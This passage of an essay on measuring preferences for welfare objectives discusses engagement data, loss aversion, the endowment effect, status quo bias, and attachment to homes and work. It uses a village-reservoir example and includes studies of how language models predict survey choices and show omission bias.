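Watching people avoids both invented answers and strategic ones, at least while they don't know that anyone is watching. But an observer then has to work backwards from behaviour to preferences, and the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. *Aggregation* calls this the inversion problem and gives the example of doctors, whose prescribing changes over the day as they get tired. A system trained on all their decisions would learn the tiredness along with the medicine. (Even in theory, as an earlier section explained, behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their biases.)

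In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user of an online platform as having an impulsive side, which wants the next item now, and a deliberate side, which cares about long-term benefits. The platform sees only how much the user consumes, which may increase because the content is better or because it is harder to stop.

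A simplified version shows how a user's behaviour can differ from what she values. Suppose the first post in a visit is worth 3 to her, and each further post subtracts 0.2 because it wastes her time. After each post, she impulsively views another with probability p, so she sees p/(1 − p) further posts on average.

| Chance of continuing (p) | Average posts per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
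|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.8 |

A platform that maximised posts per visit would prefer the last row, where the user would be better off without the visit. If she foresaw this, she might delete the app, and the platform would eventually notice. But if she also opens the app on impulse, the usage data will not show the problem.

Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in 2023. For about 800 users, they collected the tweets chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and the most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed, then asked the users what they thought of both. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Of those political tweets, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the political tweets among the most recent ones. The algorithm's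 selection also made users feel worse about their political opponents.

Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility in their feeds. It also risked showing people more from their own side, because users tended to give lower ratings to tweets from the other side. So stated preferences were a better target than engagement in this case, although following them closely might cause other problems.

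### Staying because everyone else stays

Even a considered choice with real money at stake can mislead a planner when the value of the chosen option depends on what other people choose. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues demonstrated this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), with over 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 and Instagram users wanted $47.

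An economist would normally conclude that the platforms benefit their users by about those amounts. But the researchers also asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university deactivate at once. On average, TikTok users would pay $28 and Instagram users $10. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform hadn't existed.

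The two answers are consistent. Compared with her present situation, a TikTok user values leaving alone at −$59, because her friends carry on without her, and leaving with everyone else at +$28. Being off the platform is therefore $87 worse when others stay on it, and this difference keeps people there. A planner that added up individual WTAs would record a benefit of $59 per user and try to protect the platform, even though the average user would pay for everyone to leave. The planner's figure would have the wrong sign even if every user answered honestly and made no mistakes. The amounts may not apply elsewhere, because students may be unusual in how much they depend on a shared platform, and a month's break is different from a permanent one.

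In the village, the same effect could make the loss look too small. A household might want $80,000 to leave while its neighbours are there but only $50,000 once most of them have gone and the school has closed. If the city bought the homes one at a time, later sellers would accept less, and their prices would not include what they had already lost when the others moved away.

### Letting a language model answer

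Surveys are slow and expensive, so developers may ask a language model to predict people's answers instead. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The study used 28 short life stories covering work, family, hobbies and death, and varied details such as the person's income, age at death and hardship at work. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and chose which life they would prefer to live. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs. The survey results had not yet been published, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

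Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. The model agreed with a person more often, 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. Agreement between people is a weak benchmark, though, because people are inconsistent. When the same people saw a pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time, while the model repeated its choice more than 90% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in a typical pair about 80% of people truly preferred the same story, and that the model picked the majority's choice in 86% to 92% of pairs.

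A welfare objective also needs rates of exchange, such as how much income makes up for a year of life. The human data were precise enough to compare only two of these rates, for longevity and for hardship at work. When the model answered directly, both of its rates were within 50% of the human values. When it reasoned first, it was better at predicting which story people would choose, but its rates were off by 50% to 150%. But the order of the stories affected the direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people, and in the opposite direction.

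Such a model could help researchers test questions before a survey, or make the results of a small survey more precise. It is much less suited to replacing the respondents. Telling GPT-5.4 a person's age, family situation and attitudes didn't noticeably improve its predictions, so it was predicting what a typical American would choose. A model that always gave the majority's answer would leave out the 20% who disagree about a typical pair of stories. In the reservoir case, it would give the city's view and leave out the villagers, who are 0.2% of households.

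The study also compared complete hypothetical lives, so participants had nothing to give up. The results therefore don't show whether a model would reproduce the gap between WTP and WTA or predict which ten households would refuse to sell. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be copying people's biases along with their preferences. If developers used the model's answers to train another system, they would have no independent evidence for catching such errors.

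### What an optimiser can safely use

A survey can be accurate enough to describe public opinion and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose a planner compares 100 water plans that are all equally good, and each survey estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $20 per household. The plan with the highest estimate will look about $50 better than it is, because the planner has picked the one with the largest overestimate. More respondents would reduce this error, and a fresh survey about the chosen plan would reveal it. Neither would help if the errors were systematic, as when people ignore the size of a plan or can't stop scrolling, and the planner would then be selecting for whatever caused them.

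The most suitable answers are therefore those whose errors the planner can't influence. Yes-or-no votes on a few complete plans, with a compulsory cost and a large sample, come close to meeting this standard, provided support falls as the price rises and grows with the size of the plan. Repeated comparisons of familiar outcomes can also show which considerations matter to people and roughly how much. Open-ended sums that nobody will have to pay are too easy to inflate. Engagement is worse, because the system being optimised can change the behaviour it measures. A language model's guesses might help narrow a list of plans, but people should make the final comparison.

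By this standard, the city's $150 is usable if it comes from a careful referendum survey. The villagers' answers are good evidence that they want to stay, but much weaker evidence that the right figure is $80,000 rather than $60,000 or $100,000, a range wide enough to reverse the decision. Because there are only 100 households, the city could skip the survey and make each one a real offer that takes effect only if every household accepts. Each household would then be deciding about the loss of the whole village, for money it would actually receive.

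## Whether reluctance to lose is a preference or a mistake

Suppose every village household turned down a real offer of $75,000. The planner would know that they meant what they said, but it would still have to decide whether their reluctance was a preference or a mistake before it could set the normative weight π.

If loss aversion is a preference, people should feel actual losses more strongly than equal gains, even after plenty of practice. If it is a mistake, it should fade with experience, and losses should feel less bad than people expect. Testing these predictions may not settle the question, because a dealer who learns to part with goods easily may have lost a preference rather than corrected an error, and some errors persist however much people practice. The gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) may also have little to do with losses.

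### What happened in the mug markets

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tried to rule out confusion. They first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens, and told each student how much cash they would get for a token, so its value didn't depend on whether the student already owned it. Over three rounds, exactly as many tokens changed hands as theory predicts.

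The experimenters then gave mugs to half the students and ran four more markets under the same rules. Because they handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half should have ended up with a new owner, but only about a fifth of that number did. Over four experiments of this kind, students made 91% of the predicted trades in tokens and 31% in goods such as mugs and pens. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices did not shrink over four or five rounds.

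In another experiment, a random draw set the price, so sellers could not push it up, yet the median seller still wanted $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25. Other students bargained in pairs for as long as they liked. Of 35 pairs, 29 agreed to trade a ticket worth $3 to one student and $5 to the other. Only seven pairs traded a chocolate bar, although about half would have been expected to.

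Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that many such gaps reflect real preferences, which depend on what a person already has. Their controls make it hard to attribute the gaps to bargaining habits or to misunderstanding the rules. But a student who understands the market can still misjudge how much she would miss a mug, and the experimenters didn't follow up with the sellers to find out.

### From λ to a price

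Economists have measured loss aversion many times since, mostly with bets. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual estimates vary much more. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), a quarter were below 1.34 and a quarter were above 2.37. Two smaller reviews had found lower averages, of 1.31 for bets and between 1.49 and 1.73 for consumers' choices of brands.

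A planner might hope to use λ to turn the villagers' WTP into a WTA. Suppose that a home is worth G to its owner, leaving loss aversion aside, and that each dollar matters equally. An owner who counts losing the home λ times over wants λG for it. If she also treats the money she would spend to keep it as a loss, she pays only G/λ, and

WTA/WTP = λG ÷ (G/λ) = λ².

If she doesn't treat spending as a loss, she pays G and the ratio of WTA to WTP is λ. With a λ of 1.955, the villagers' WTP of $3 million implies a WTA of $11.5 million if they treat spending as a loss and $5.9 million if they don't. The planner would leave the valley alone in the first case and build in the second.

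The mug experiments give mixed evidence on which version is right. In the experiment described earlier, students choosing between a mug and cash wanted only slightly more than buyers offered, so buyers hardly seemed to treat spending money as a loss. When the experimenters repeated this at another university and left the price tags on the mugs, buyers offered $2.00 and choosers wanted $3.50.

Removing loss aversion from the objective also depends on whether spending counts as a loss. If it doesn't, a villager's home is worth her willingness to pay, $30,000. If it does, the home is worth the square root of 30,000 × 80,000, or about $49,000. A planner who treats $30,000 as the unbiased figure is assuming that loss aversion affects only the villagers' selling prices.

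### People who mind losses less than gains

An average λ of about 2 also hides people who are not loss averse at all. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60% took it, compared with 28% of a student sample. Economists had predicted about 30% for both groups.

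Longer sequences of questions gave similar results. In three samples of the general population, 47% to 57% of people gave losses less weight than gains, which the researchers call loss tolerance. The share among students was 16% to 32%. This may partly explain the difference from the meta-analysis, since about half of its studies recruited participants from universities. The Americans were not simply fond of gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90.

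Loss aversion was more common among people who scored well on a test of cognitive ability. This is evidence against treating it as a failure of reasoning, although turning down good bets and accepting bad ones can both be costly. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a financial shock. Some of them may fear losses too little, and a planner that divided everybody's losses by 2 to correct for loss aversion would make their answers worse.

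Not all students are loss averse. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,524 participants and classed about a quarter as giving gains more weight than losses. In one experiment, students chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row, and otherwise would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. Raising the chance of the $20 from 5% to 45% doesn't change the expected pay for each extra row. But the more loss averse students were, the more this change tended to increase the number of rows they chose, as if they had begun to regard a larger sum as normal.

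This suggests that people measure losses against what they expect to have as well as what they own. Averaging over everyone would have hidden much of the effect. A villager who has long expected the flood may therefore ask for less than a neighbour who learned of it yesterday.

### The same people as buyers and sellers

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who weigh losses heavily in bets should show a large gap between WTA and WTP. Most experiments can't check this, because they ask some people to sell and others to buy. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked the same people to do both. They ran four surveys between 2015 and 2020 with representative samples of American adults, 4,000 people in all. For one survey, they questioned 1,465 of the original participants again after six months.

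Participants named buying and selling prices for two lottery tickets, such as one with an even chance of paying about $10 or nothing. They knew the researchers would carry out one or two of their choices. The researchers used tickets rather than mugs because people might be loss averse about mugs but not about money. With tickets, the endowment effect and loss aversion both concern money, which makes this the most favorable test of the theory.

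On average, people showed the usual gap between selling and buying prices, wanting 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it but being willing to pay 68% to buy it. But only 58% of participants asked more than they would pay. 12% gave the same price for both, and 30% would pay more than they would accept.

The researchers measured loss aversion in three ways. Two of the measures had no detectable relationship with the endowment effect. On the third, people who seemed more loss averse had a slightly smaller endowment effect, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this. Answers to two versions of the same question correlated at between 0.64 and 0.83. There was also still no significant positive relationship after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

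Chapman and colleagues found almost no relationship between the price people would accept for a lottery ticket (WTA) and the price they would pay for one (WTP). After adjusting for measurement error, the correlation was −0.11, so WTP explains only about 1% of the variation in WTA. WTA correlated with how people valued lotteries in other questions where the lottery was the starting point, and WTP with how they valued them where money was the starting point. People seem to have one fairly stable attitude to giving up a gamble and another to acquiring one.

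There are exceptions. The correlation between the two prices was 0.32 among the 5% of participants with the highest scores on an intelligence test, and 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh. An earlier study found that more loss-averse students at Brown University had a larger endowment effect. Of two German studies of people outside universities, one found this link and the other did not. The theory may describe some people, including many of those economists usually study, without describing the general public.

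### What this does to conversions

The low correlation between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) matters more than the average gap for an objective that estimates one from the other. A planner who knows only the villagers' WTP could multiply the total by a suitable ratio and get roughly the right total WTA, because errors about individual households would cancel out. But the planner couldn't tell which households stood to lose most, and paying each one a fixed multiple of its WTP would overpay some and underpay others.

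To convert total willingness to pay (WTP) into total willingness to accept (WTA), the planner needs the ratio of average WTA to average WTP. In the lottery surveys, this was 90/68, or 1.32. The average of each person's own ratio was 2.07, because a few people who would pay almost nothing had very large ratios. The median person's ratio was 1.18. Using 2.07 would overstate the sellers' total loss by more than half.

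Correcting for bias is harder still. A planner might use a few bets to estimate each villager's λ, then divide her asking price by it. But in these surveys, λ was unrelated to the gap this adjustment is meant to correct. Any calculation that uses π has the same problem, because the planner must first know how much of the gap is due to loss aversion. Homes cost far more than lottery tickets, so the villagers' gap may have other causes.

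### Other reasons for asking more

People may instead be reluctant to sell because they dislike bad deals. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, gave some participants a university water bottle and showed it to others. The median owner wanted £4 for the bottle and the median buyer offered £1. Both groups then estimated shop prices for water bottles of every grade, and their estimates were nearly the same. In a later experiment, owners didn't think more highly of the product's quality than buyers did either. Owners asked for about what they thought a product of that quality should cost, while buyers offered much less.

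Achtypi and colleagues also describe a test by Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick, who changed the price tag on a box of sweets. With a tag of $1.49, sellers wanted $1.58 and buyers offered $1.20. With a tag of $4.00, sellers wanted $2.88, but buyers offered only $1.54. How much a seller likes the sweets shouldn't depend on the tag. If the sellers were mainly trying not to be cheated, their prices overstate how much they would have missed the sweets.

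A villager might likewise refuse to sell below the market price even if she had no special fondness for her house, because she would have to buy another one. That would be sensible, but it can't explain why she holds out for $80,000 when the market price is $60,000, as assumed earlier.

Another explanation is caution. Suppose someone isn't sure whether an object is worth $2 or $5 to her. To be safe, she won't sell it for less than $5 or pay more than $2 for it. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva have formalized this idea. The theory fits the lottery surveys, because a person can be unsure what a ticket is worth without being unsure how to weigh a gain against a loss. On this account, a villager's $30,000 and $80,000 are the two ends of a range, and neither is a biased version of the other. The planner could narrow the range by giving her better information, for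 example by letting her family live in the new village for a few months before she decides.

People may also be wary of trading itself. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish uncertainty about which good is better from uncertainty about what will happen in a trade. They made some participants trade away their goods several times. When these participants could later choose freely, they no longer favoured what they already had. Nothing had happened to make them care less about the goods, so their earlier reluctance looks more like a habit than a preference.

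That fits a series of studies by the economist John List. In 2003 List found that experienced sports memorabilia dealers traded about as often as standard theory predicts, while ordinary collectors were reluctant to trade what they had. A year later List found the same pattern when card traders could exchange mugs and chocolate bars, though only people who made about a dozen trades a month were clearly less attached to what they had. But people who don't mind giving things up might be more likely to become dealers. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, therefore gave some people trading experience in an experiment, and found that experience alone can remove the reluctance to trade.

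These results are strong evidence against treating every endowment effect as a lasting preference, but weaker evidence about homes. Dealers hold goods to sell them, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had already said they would expect no endowment effect for such goods. Villagers don't trade their homes often enough to become experienced sellers, so a planner has no experienced villagers' prices to use instead.

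The explanations call for different responses from the planner, and several may apply to the same household.

| Why a household might ask for $80,000 | What the planner could do |
|---|---|
| It would suffer from the loss as much as it expects | Count the full amount |
| It overestimates how long it would suffer | Show it how people fared after similar moves |
| It is unsure what the home is worth to it | Offer a trial stay in the new village |
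| It fears a bad deal | Publish independent valuations and pay every household on the same terms |
| It distrusts the sale | Put the money and the new house in its name before it leaves |

Each of the last four responses lets the household revise its own price, so the planner doesn't have to guess π.

### How losses feel when they happen

In 2006 Deborah Kermer and colleagues tested whether losses hurt as much as people expect. Participants predicted that losing money in a small gamble would affect their feelings more than winning the same amount. When they gambled, losing affected them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain the loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. Kermer and colleagues concluded that the difference between the effects of losing and winning is greater in people's forecasts than in their experience.

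If that were true of all losses, a welfare objective based on experience should largely ignore loss aversion. But losing a few dollars in a laboratory is easy to forget, and evidence on bigger losses suggests otherwise. In 2018 Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues compared economic growth with people's reported well-being, using polls from more than 150 countries, answers from 2.3 million Americans and four decades of European surveys. They found that well-being fell more than twice as much when the economy shrank by 1% as it rose when the economy grew by 1%.

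The ratio is very close to the usual λ, but it may not measure the same thing. Recessions put people out of work, which hurts them more than the lost income alone, and frighten people who keep their jobs. Well-being could fall sharply for these reasons even if nobody gave losses extra weight for being losses.

As a rough illustration, suppose the villagers' loss would really feel twice as bad as an equal gain would feel good. Each home is worth $30,000 apart from loss aversion, so the loss would be $60,000 per household. That corresponds to a π of 0.6, and the planner would build the reservoir. To reject it, the planner would need evidence that the loss felt at least 2.5 times as bad. Neither study can provide such a figure for people who lose their homes.

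### Testing a preference for the status quo

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, which examines judgments that favour the present state of affairs and doesn't require measuring anyone's feelings. If someone thinks that either increasing or decreasing some quantity would make things worse, they are claiming that the present level is the best available, and they should explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view.

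Suppose the water level in a city's reservoir is 40 metres, and the council objects to both raising and lowering it by a metre. The objections make sense if engineers chose 40 metres after careful study. But if the level depends only on where somebody happened to build the dam a century ago, it would be a coincidence for it to be exactly right. The council might still point to the cost of making any change, which Bostrom and Ord accept as a possible answer.

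They added a double reversal test to deal with answers of that kind. They were mainly interested in whether making people more intelligent would be good. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and threatens to lower everyone's intelligence. A medical treatment could raise it by the same amount, and most people would want to use the treatment to stay as they are. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless they undergo another treatment to prevent it. Someone who thinks they shouldn't undergo this second treatment seems to think that higher intelligence is better after all, and their original opposition to raising it looks like status quo bias.

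The test is less convincing for a village. Imagine a landslide floods the valley and the villagers rebuild their homes on higher ground. Forty years later, engineers could drain the lake, but nobody wants to go back. This wouldn't show that the villagers' parents were wrong to oppose the flood, because each generation valued the homes it had. A bias towards the status quo would produce both answers, but so would a reasonable concern for homes people have lived in.

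In a 2011 essay, the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a concern of this kind, arguing that valuing a thing is different from valuing the amount of good it contains. Someone who would destroy a fine old building whenever a slightly better one could replace it doesn't value the building, only the quality of whatever stands on the site. On this view, people have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when a replacement would be somewhat better. Cohen didn't think this reason is always decisive, so a large enough improvement can still justify a change.

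In 2015 Jacob Nebel used this idea to argue that status quo bias can be fully rational. If rationality only requires people's preferences to be consistent, people can rationally want to keep A when A exists and B when B exists. A preference for existing things of value may also be rational if rationality requires people to value what is worth valuing. An outsider can't show that the villagers are irrational just by pointing out that they would defend a different village if they had been born there.

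But this kind of conservatism applies only to things that are valuable in themselves, which might include a village or an old wood but not a pension default or a tax rate. It gives the Californian customers who have frequent power cuts no reason to prefer having them. A planner that gave the same bonus to everything that already exists would protect the power cuts along with the village, so it would need a view about which things deserve protection. The reversal test can help by identifying cases in which nobody can name anything worth keeping.

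### Voters who don't know whether they will lose

A majority can also prefer the status quo when nobody is biased and nothing valuable is at risk. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed this in 1991 with an economy of 100 voters. A reform would make 51 of them $5 richer and 49 of them $1 poorer, for a net gain of $206. If everyone knew how the reform would affect them, it would pass.

Now suppose that 49 voters know they will gain, while the other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 expects

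(2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 = −$0.76.

They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 51 to 49. If a government imposed it anyway, the 51 people who gained would learn that they had, and would vote to keep it. Everyone in the example votes according to their own expected income, though an observer who saw the same people oppose the reform and later defend it might diagnose status quo bias.

In this example, the choice of objective determines whether the planner carries out the reform. A planner that adds up voters' expected gains and losses gets 49 × 5 − 51 × 0.76, the same $206, and carries out the reform. If it instead counts how many people prefer each option, as pooled comparisons nearly do when people answer reliably, it rejects the reform. Here the sum does better than the vote, without anyone having to correct answers for bias. The winners could also promise to repay the losers, though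 voters would have to believe the promise.

The villagers in the valley know that they will lose their homes, so this model can't explain their opposition. It could explain why some city residents oppose a reservoir that would benefit most of them, for example if they don't know whose water bills will pay for it.

### Language models that prefer to do nothing

A language model used to judge welfare may be more reluctant to change things than people are. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. In some of these, a person could produce the better overall result only by breaking a moral rule. People often judge a harm that someone causes as worse than an equal harm that someone allows. The models showed this omission bias more strongly than the people did and usually recommended doing nothing.

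Most of the models also tended to answer no, whatever the question. They often reversed their advice when the researchers reworded a dilemma so that yes and no changed places, a bias that people did not show. Both tendencies also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots and concluded that this training was the likely source. If so, teaching a model what people prefer can make it more reluctant to act than the people it learned from.

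Developers have since replaced the models in that study, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5.4's sensitivity to the order of the life stories is a reason for developers to test whichever model will do the judging.

In the reservoir case, the developer could easily check for a habit of answering no by asking whether the city should flood the valley and, separately, whether it should leave the valley dry. A respondent who answered no to both would show the habit.

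Omission bias needs a different check, because a model could answer both of those questions consistently and still favour inaction. The developer could describe a second valley, which will flood naturally unless the city builds a barrier. The villagers' losses and the value of the water would be the same. Suppose the model recommends leaving the first valley dry and letting the second one flood. Some moral theories would defend that because they treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. But the villagers are equally badly off after either flood, so a model meant to measure only their welfare should give both floods the same score.

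## Whether attachments can be measured in money

The totals so far have mostly used $80,000 for each of the ten village households that refuse any sum, although the valley may mean far more to them than that. Survey researchers often get such refusals and must decide how to treat them before calculating a total.

### People who name no price

Most research on protest answers concerns people who say they would pay nothing. Researchers ask them why. Someone who can't afford to pay, or doesn't care about the wetland being valued, has given a true zero. Someone who says the polluter should pay has rejected the question, and analysts usually delete that answer.

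Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010), in *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*, analysed 22,049 people's replies to ten surveys. About 14% of them protested, but the share ranged from 3% in a survey on food safety in chicken to 56% in one on protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising water. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put the typical share at about 20%. Some of the variation comes from the surveys' different definitions of a protest, and some from how the questions were asked. People protested more often when the questions were open-ended and less often when the plan would be funded by a tax.

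Deleting protest answers is harmless only if the people who give them resemble everyone else. In the ten surveys, older people, parents and people on lower incomes were more likely to protest, so deletion leaves a younger, richer sample with fewer parents. *Choosing not to choose*, a meta-analysis of environmental choice experiments, found that excluding protest answers weakens the measured preference for the status quo. The excluded people may not have engaged with the survey, or they may really have wanted things to stay as they were.

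Refusals to sell are even harder to classify. A person who turns down every offer may be rejecting the question, or may want more than the highest sum on the list. In the village, whether the city builds depends on how the analysis treats ten such households.

| Treatment of the ten households | Village's loss | Verdict with a city gain of $7.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the total | $7.2 million | Build |
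| Count what each would pay to stay ($30,000) | $7.5 million | Tie |
| Give them the others' average ($80,000) | $8 million | Don't build |
| Cap each loss at $500,000 | $12.2 million | Don't build |
| Take them at their word | No finite figure | Don't build, whatever the city gains |

Leaving the ten out counts their loss as zero, although each of them would pay $30,000 to stay. (An analyst who deletes them from the survey but multiplies the remaining average by all 100 households is using the third row.) Valuing each of their losses at any figure above $30,000 stops the project, so the planner doesn't need to know exactly what the valley is worth to them. But if the reservoir were worth $200 to each city household, the project would fail only if the ten lost more than $280,000 each, on average, and their refusals don't show whether they would. Taking the refusals literally avoids this guess,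 but it lets a single household block any project, including one that would save lives.

### What it costs people to move

Economists have tried to price attachment to a place without asking anyone to name a sum. In *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020) gave a representative sample of Americans up to 16 choices, each between staying where they were and moving to one of two other places. The places differed in income and in features such as crime, housing costs and whether family lived nearby. Respondents gave the percentage chance that they would choose each option.

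Suppose a woman reports an 80% chance of staying when her town and another town offer the same income, and a 50% chance when the other town offers twice as much. Doubling her income just makes up for moving, so moving costs her the equivalent of 100% of her income. The researchers applied this reasoning to many choices at once and separated the cost of moving itself from removal expenses and from the features of the new place.

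The average estimated cost of moving was $54,000, about a year's household income. It was $155,000 for the just over half of respondents who described themselves as rooted in their community, and $23,000 for those who considered themselves mobile. Individual estimates varied even more. Nearly a quarter were above $100,000, and a fifth were zero or below. People who later moved had much lower estimated costs than people who stayed, which suggests that the answers measured something real.

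Even a move of 0.2 miles cost respondents $34,000 on average. Rehousing the villagers close to the old site might therefore remove only part of their loss, although these respondents imagined moving alone while their neighbourhood stayed. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the villagers' $80,000, because respondents may have expected the higher income to continue for years, which would be worth more to them than a one-off payment of the same size.

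The main estimates put a price on most respondents' attachment but leave out those whose attachment is hardest to price, the 12% who gave a 100% chance of staying in every choice. Koşar and colleagues describe these respondents' moving costs as infinitely large. These respondents tended to be older and poorer and were much more likely to be rooted, but they also spent less time on the survey, so some may have been careless.

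### When the state forces a sale

In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take homes for a redevelopment scheme. The city's agent had bought most of the 115 plots from willing sellers, but the owners of 15 had refused. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Between 80% and 90% of Americans disapproved of the decision. *Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights* (Nadler and Diamond, 2008) reports two experiments run to find out why.

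In the first, 568 people imagined owning a home worth $200,000 that a county wanted for a children's hospital, a shopping mall or an unstated purpose. The county offered a very similar home nearby and moving expenses, and could force a sale if the owner refused. Only 19% accepted without further payment. About 36% wanted at least another $100,000, and 9.4% said no sum would be enough.

How long the family had owned the home made a large difference. After two years of ownership, 5% refused any sum, and the others wanted an average of $27,200 extra. After 100 years, 14% refused, and the others wanted an average of $75,500 extra. The purpose had no clear effect on the price or the refusals, though people felt better about moving for a hospital. The form of the question also affected the price. People who picked from a list of sums up to $1 million wanted $67,000 on average, while those who wrote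 in their own figure wanted $32,000.

In the second experiment, a private developer made the offer and nobody mentioned a forced sale. This time 15% refused any sum. When participants then learned that the government would take the home for its market value, their average fairness rating for the move fell from 4.5 to 2.6 on a nine-point scale. The worse terms may explain some of that drop, since the government no longer offered a replacement home or moving expenses.

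Lee (2016) treats the loss of autonomy separately from the loss of sentimental value. A larger payment could compensate Dery for her memories of the house without giving her any say in whether to leave it. American courts generally don't compensate owners for either loss. According to *Taking Compensation Private* (2006), they award only the market price because they have no way to measure what a property is worth to its owner. JD Supra's *How to Make Just Compensation More Just* adds that owners who already wanted to move would have a reason to exaggerate their attachment.

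Some proposals estimate an owner's loss without asking the owner to put a price on it. In 1973 the legal scholar Robert Ellickson suggested basing compensation partly on how long the owner had held the property. This is easy to check, and in Nadler and Diamond's experiments longer ownership went with higher demands. Macia would estimate the loss from its effect on well-being. Market price may also understate what owners receive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Takers May Minimize Undercompensation by Not Taking High-Value Properties* argues that many owners get more than market price through relocation assistance or negotiation, and that officials can choose sites where owners are less attached.

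### How displaced people fared

Studies of people who have moved show how much of the loss remains. In 1963 the psychologist Marc Fried reported on residents of Boston's West End, a working-class district that the city had demolished. About two years after moving, 26% of the women still felt sad or depressed, and another 20% had felt that way for at least six months. Most residents had been tenants, so few were paid for a home, and the study can't show whether more money would have helped.

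In 2005, the anthropologist Thayer Scudder compared dam resettlement schemes around the world. In 36 of the 44 cases with enough evidence, most displaced people ended up with lower living standards. Five schemes restored living standards and three improved them. Many of these schemes paid little or badly, so they are a warning about what planners usually deliver, but they don't prove that compensation can't work.

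An Icelandic case had better results. In 1973 lava destroyed about a third of the houses on the island of Heimaey, and the owners received compensation. Emi Nakamura, Jósef Sigurdsson and Jón Steinsson found that people under 25 whose family home was destroyed later earned much more and spent longer in education than those whose home survived. Their parents earned slightly less. Earnings don't measure how much anyone missed the old house, but a village household's asking price probably reflects the parents' attachment more than the children's prospects.

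### Attachment to work

A job's wage doesn't show how much a person would miss the work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers to rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks. Before answering, workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

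Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, found that 202 workers most wanted to automate tasks that felt pointless. Their wish to automate a task rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in the task's pointlessness score. But AI may not automate those tasks first. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that workers associated creativity, autonomy and positive feelings more strongly with the tasks most exposed to AI than with other tasks.

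A planner can use these ratings to decide which tasks to leave alone, but not to work out how much extra output would justify taking one away. An average above 3 can also include a few people who would hate to lose the task. A reservation income, the income a person would need before giving up work, could put a monetary value on attachment to a job. *What is Work For?* (2026) uses such a measure, but none of its respondents had to leave a job, and it warns that people may overstate their attachment when the choice has no consequences for them.

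### Objections to naming a price

Some philosophers would object to these prices even if they were accurate. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, including use, respect and love, and that a price suits only things they value for use. A woman who looks after her parents' graves in the valley isn't enjoying a service for which she could accept a substitute plus cash. Anderson also objected that valuation surveys treat people as consumers with something to sell when they should ask them, as citizens, for reasons. On this view, protest answers are reasonable because the surveys ask the wrong question.

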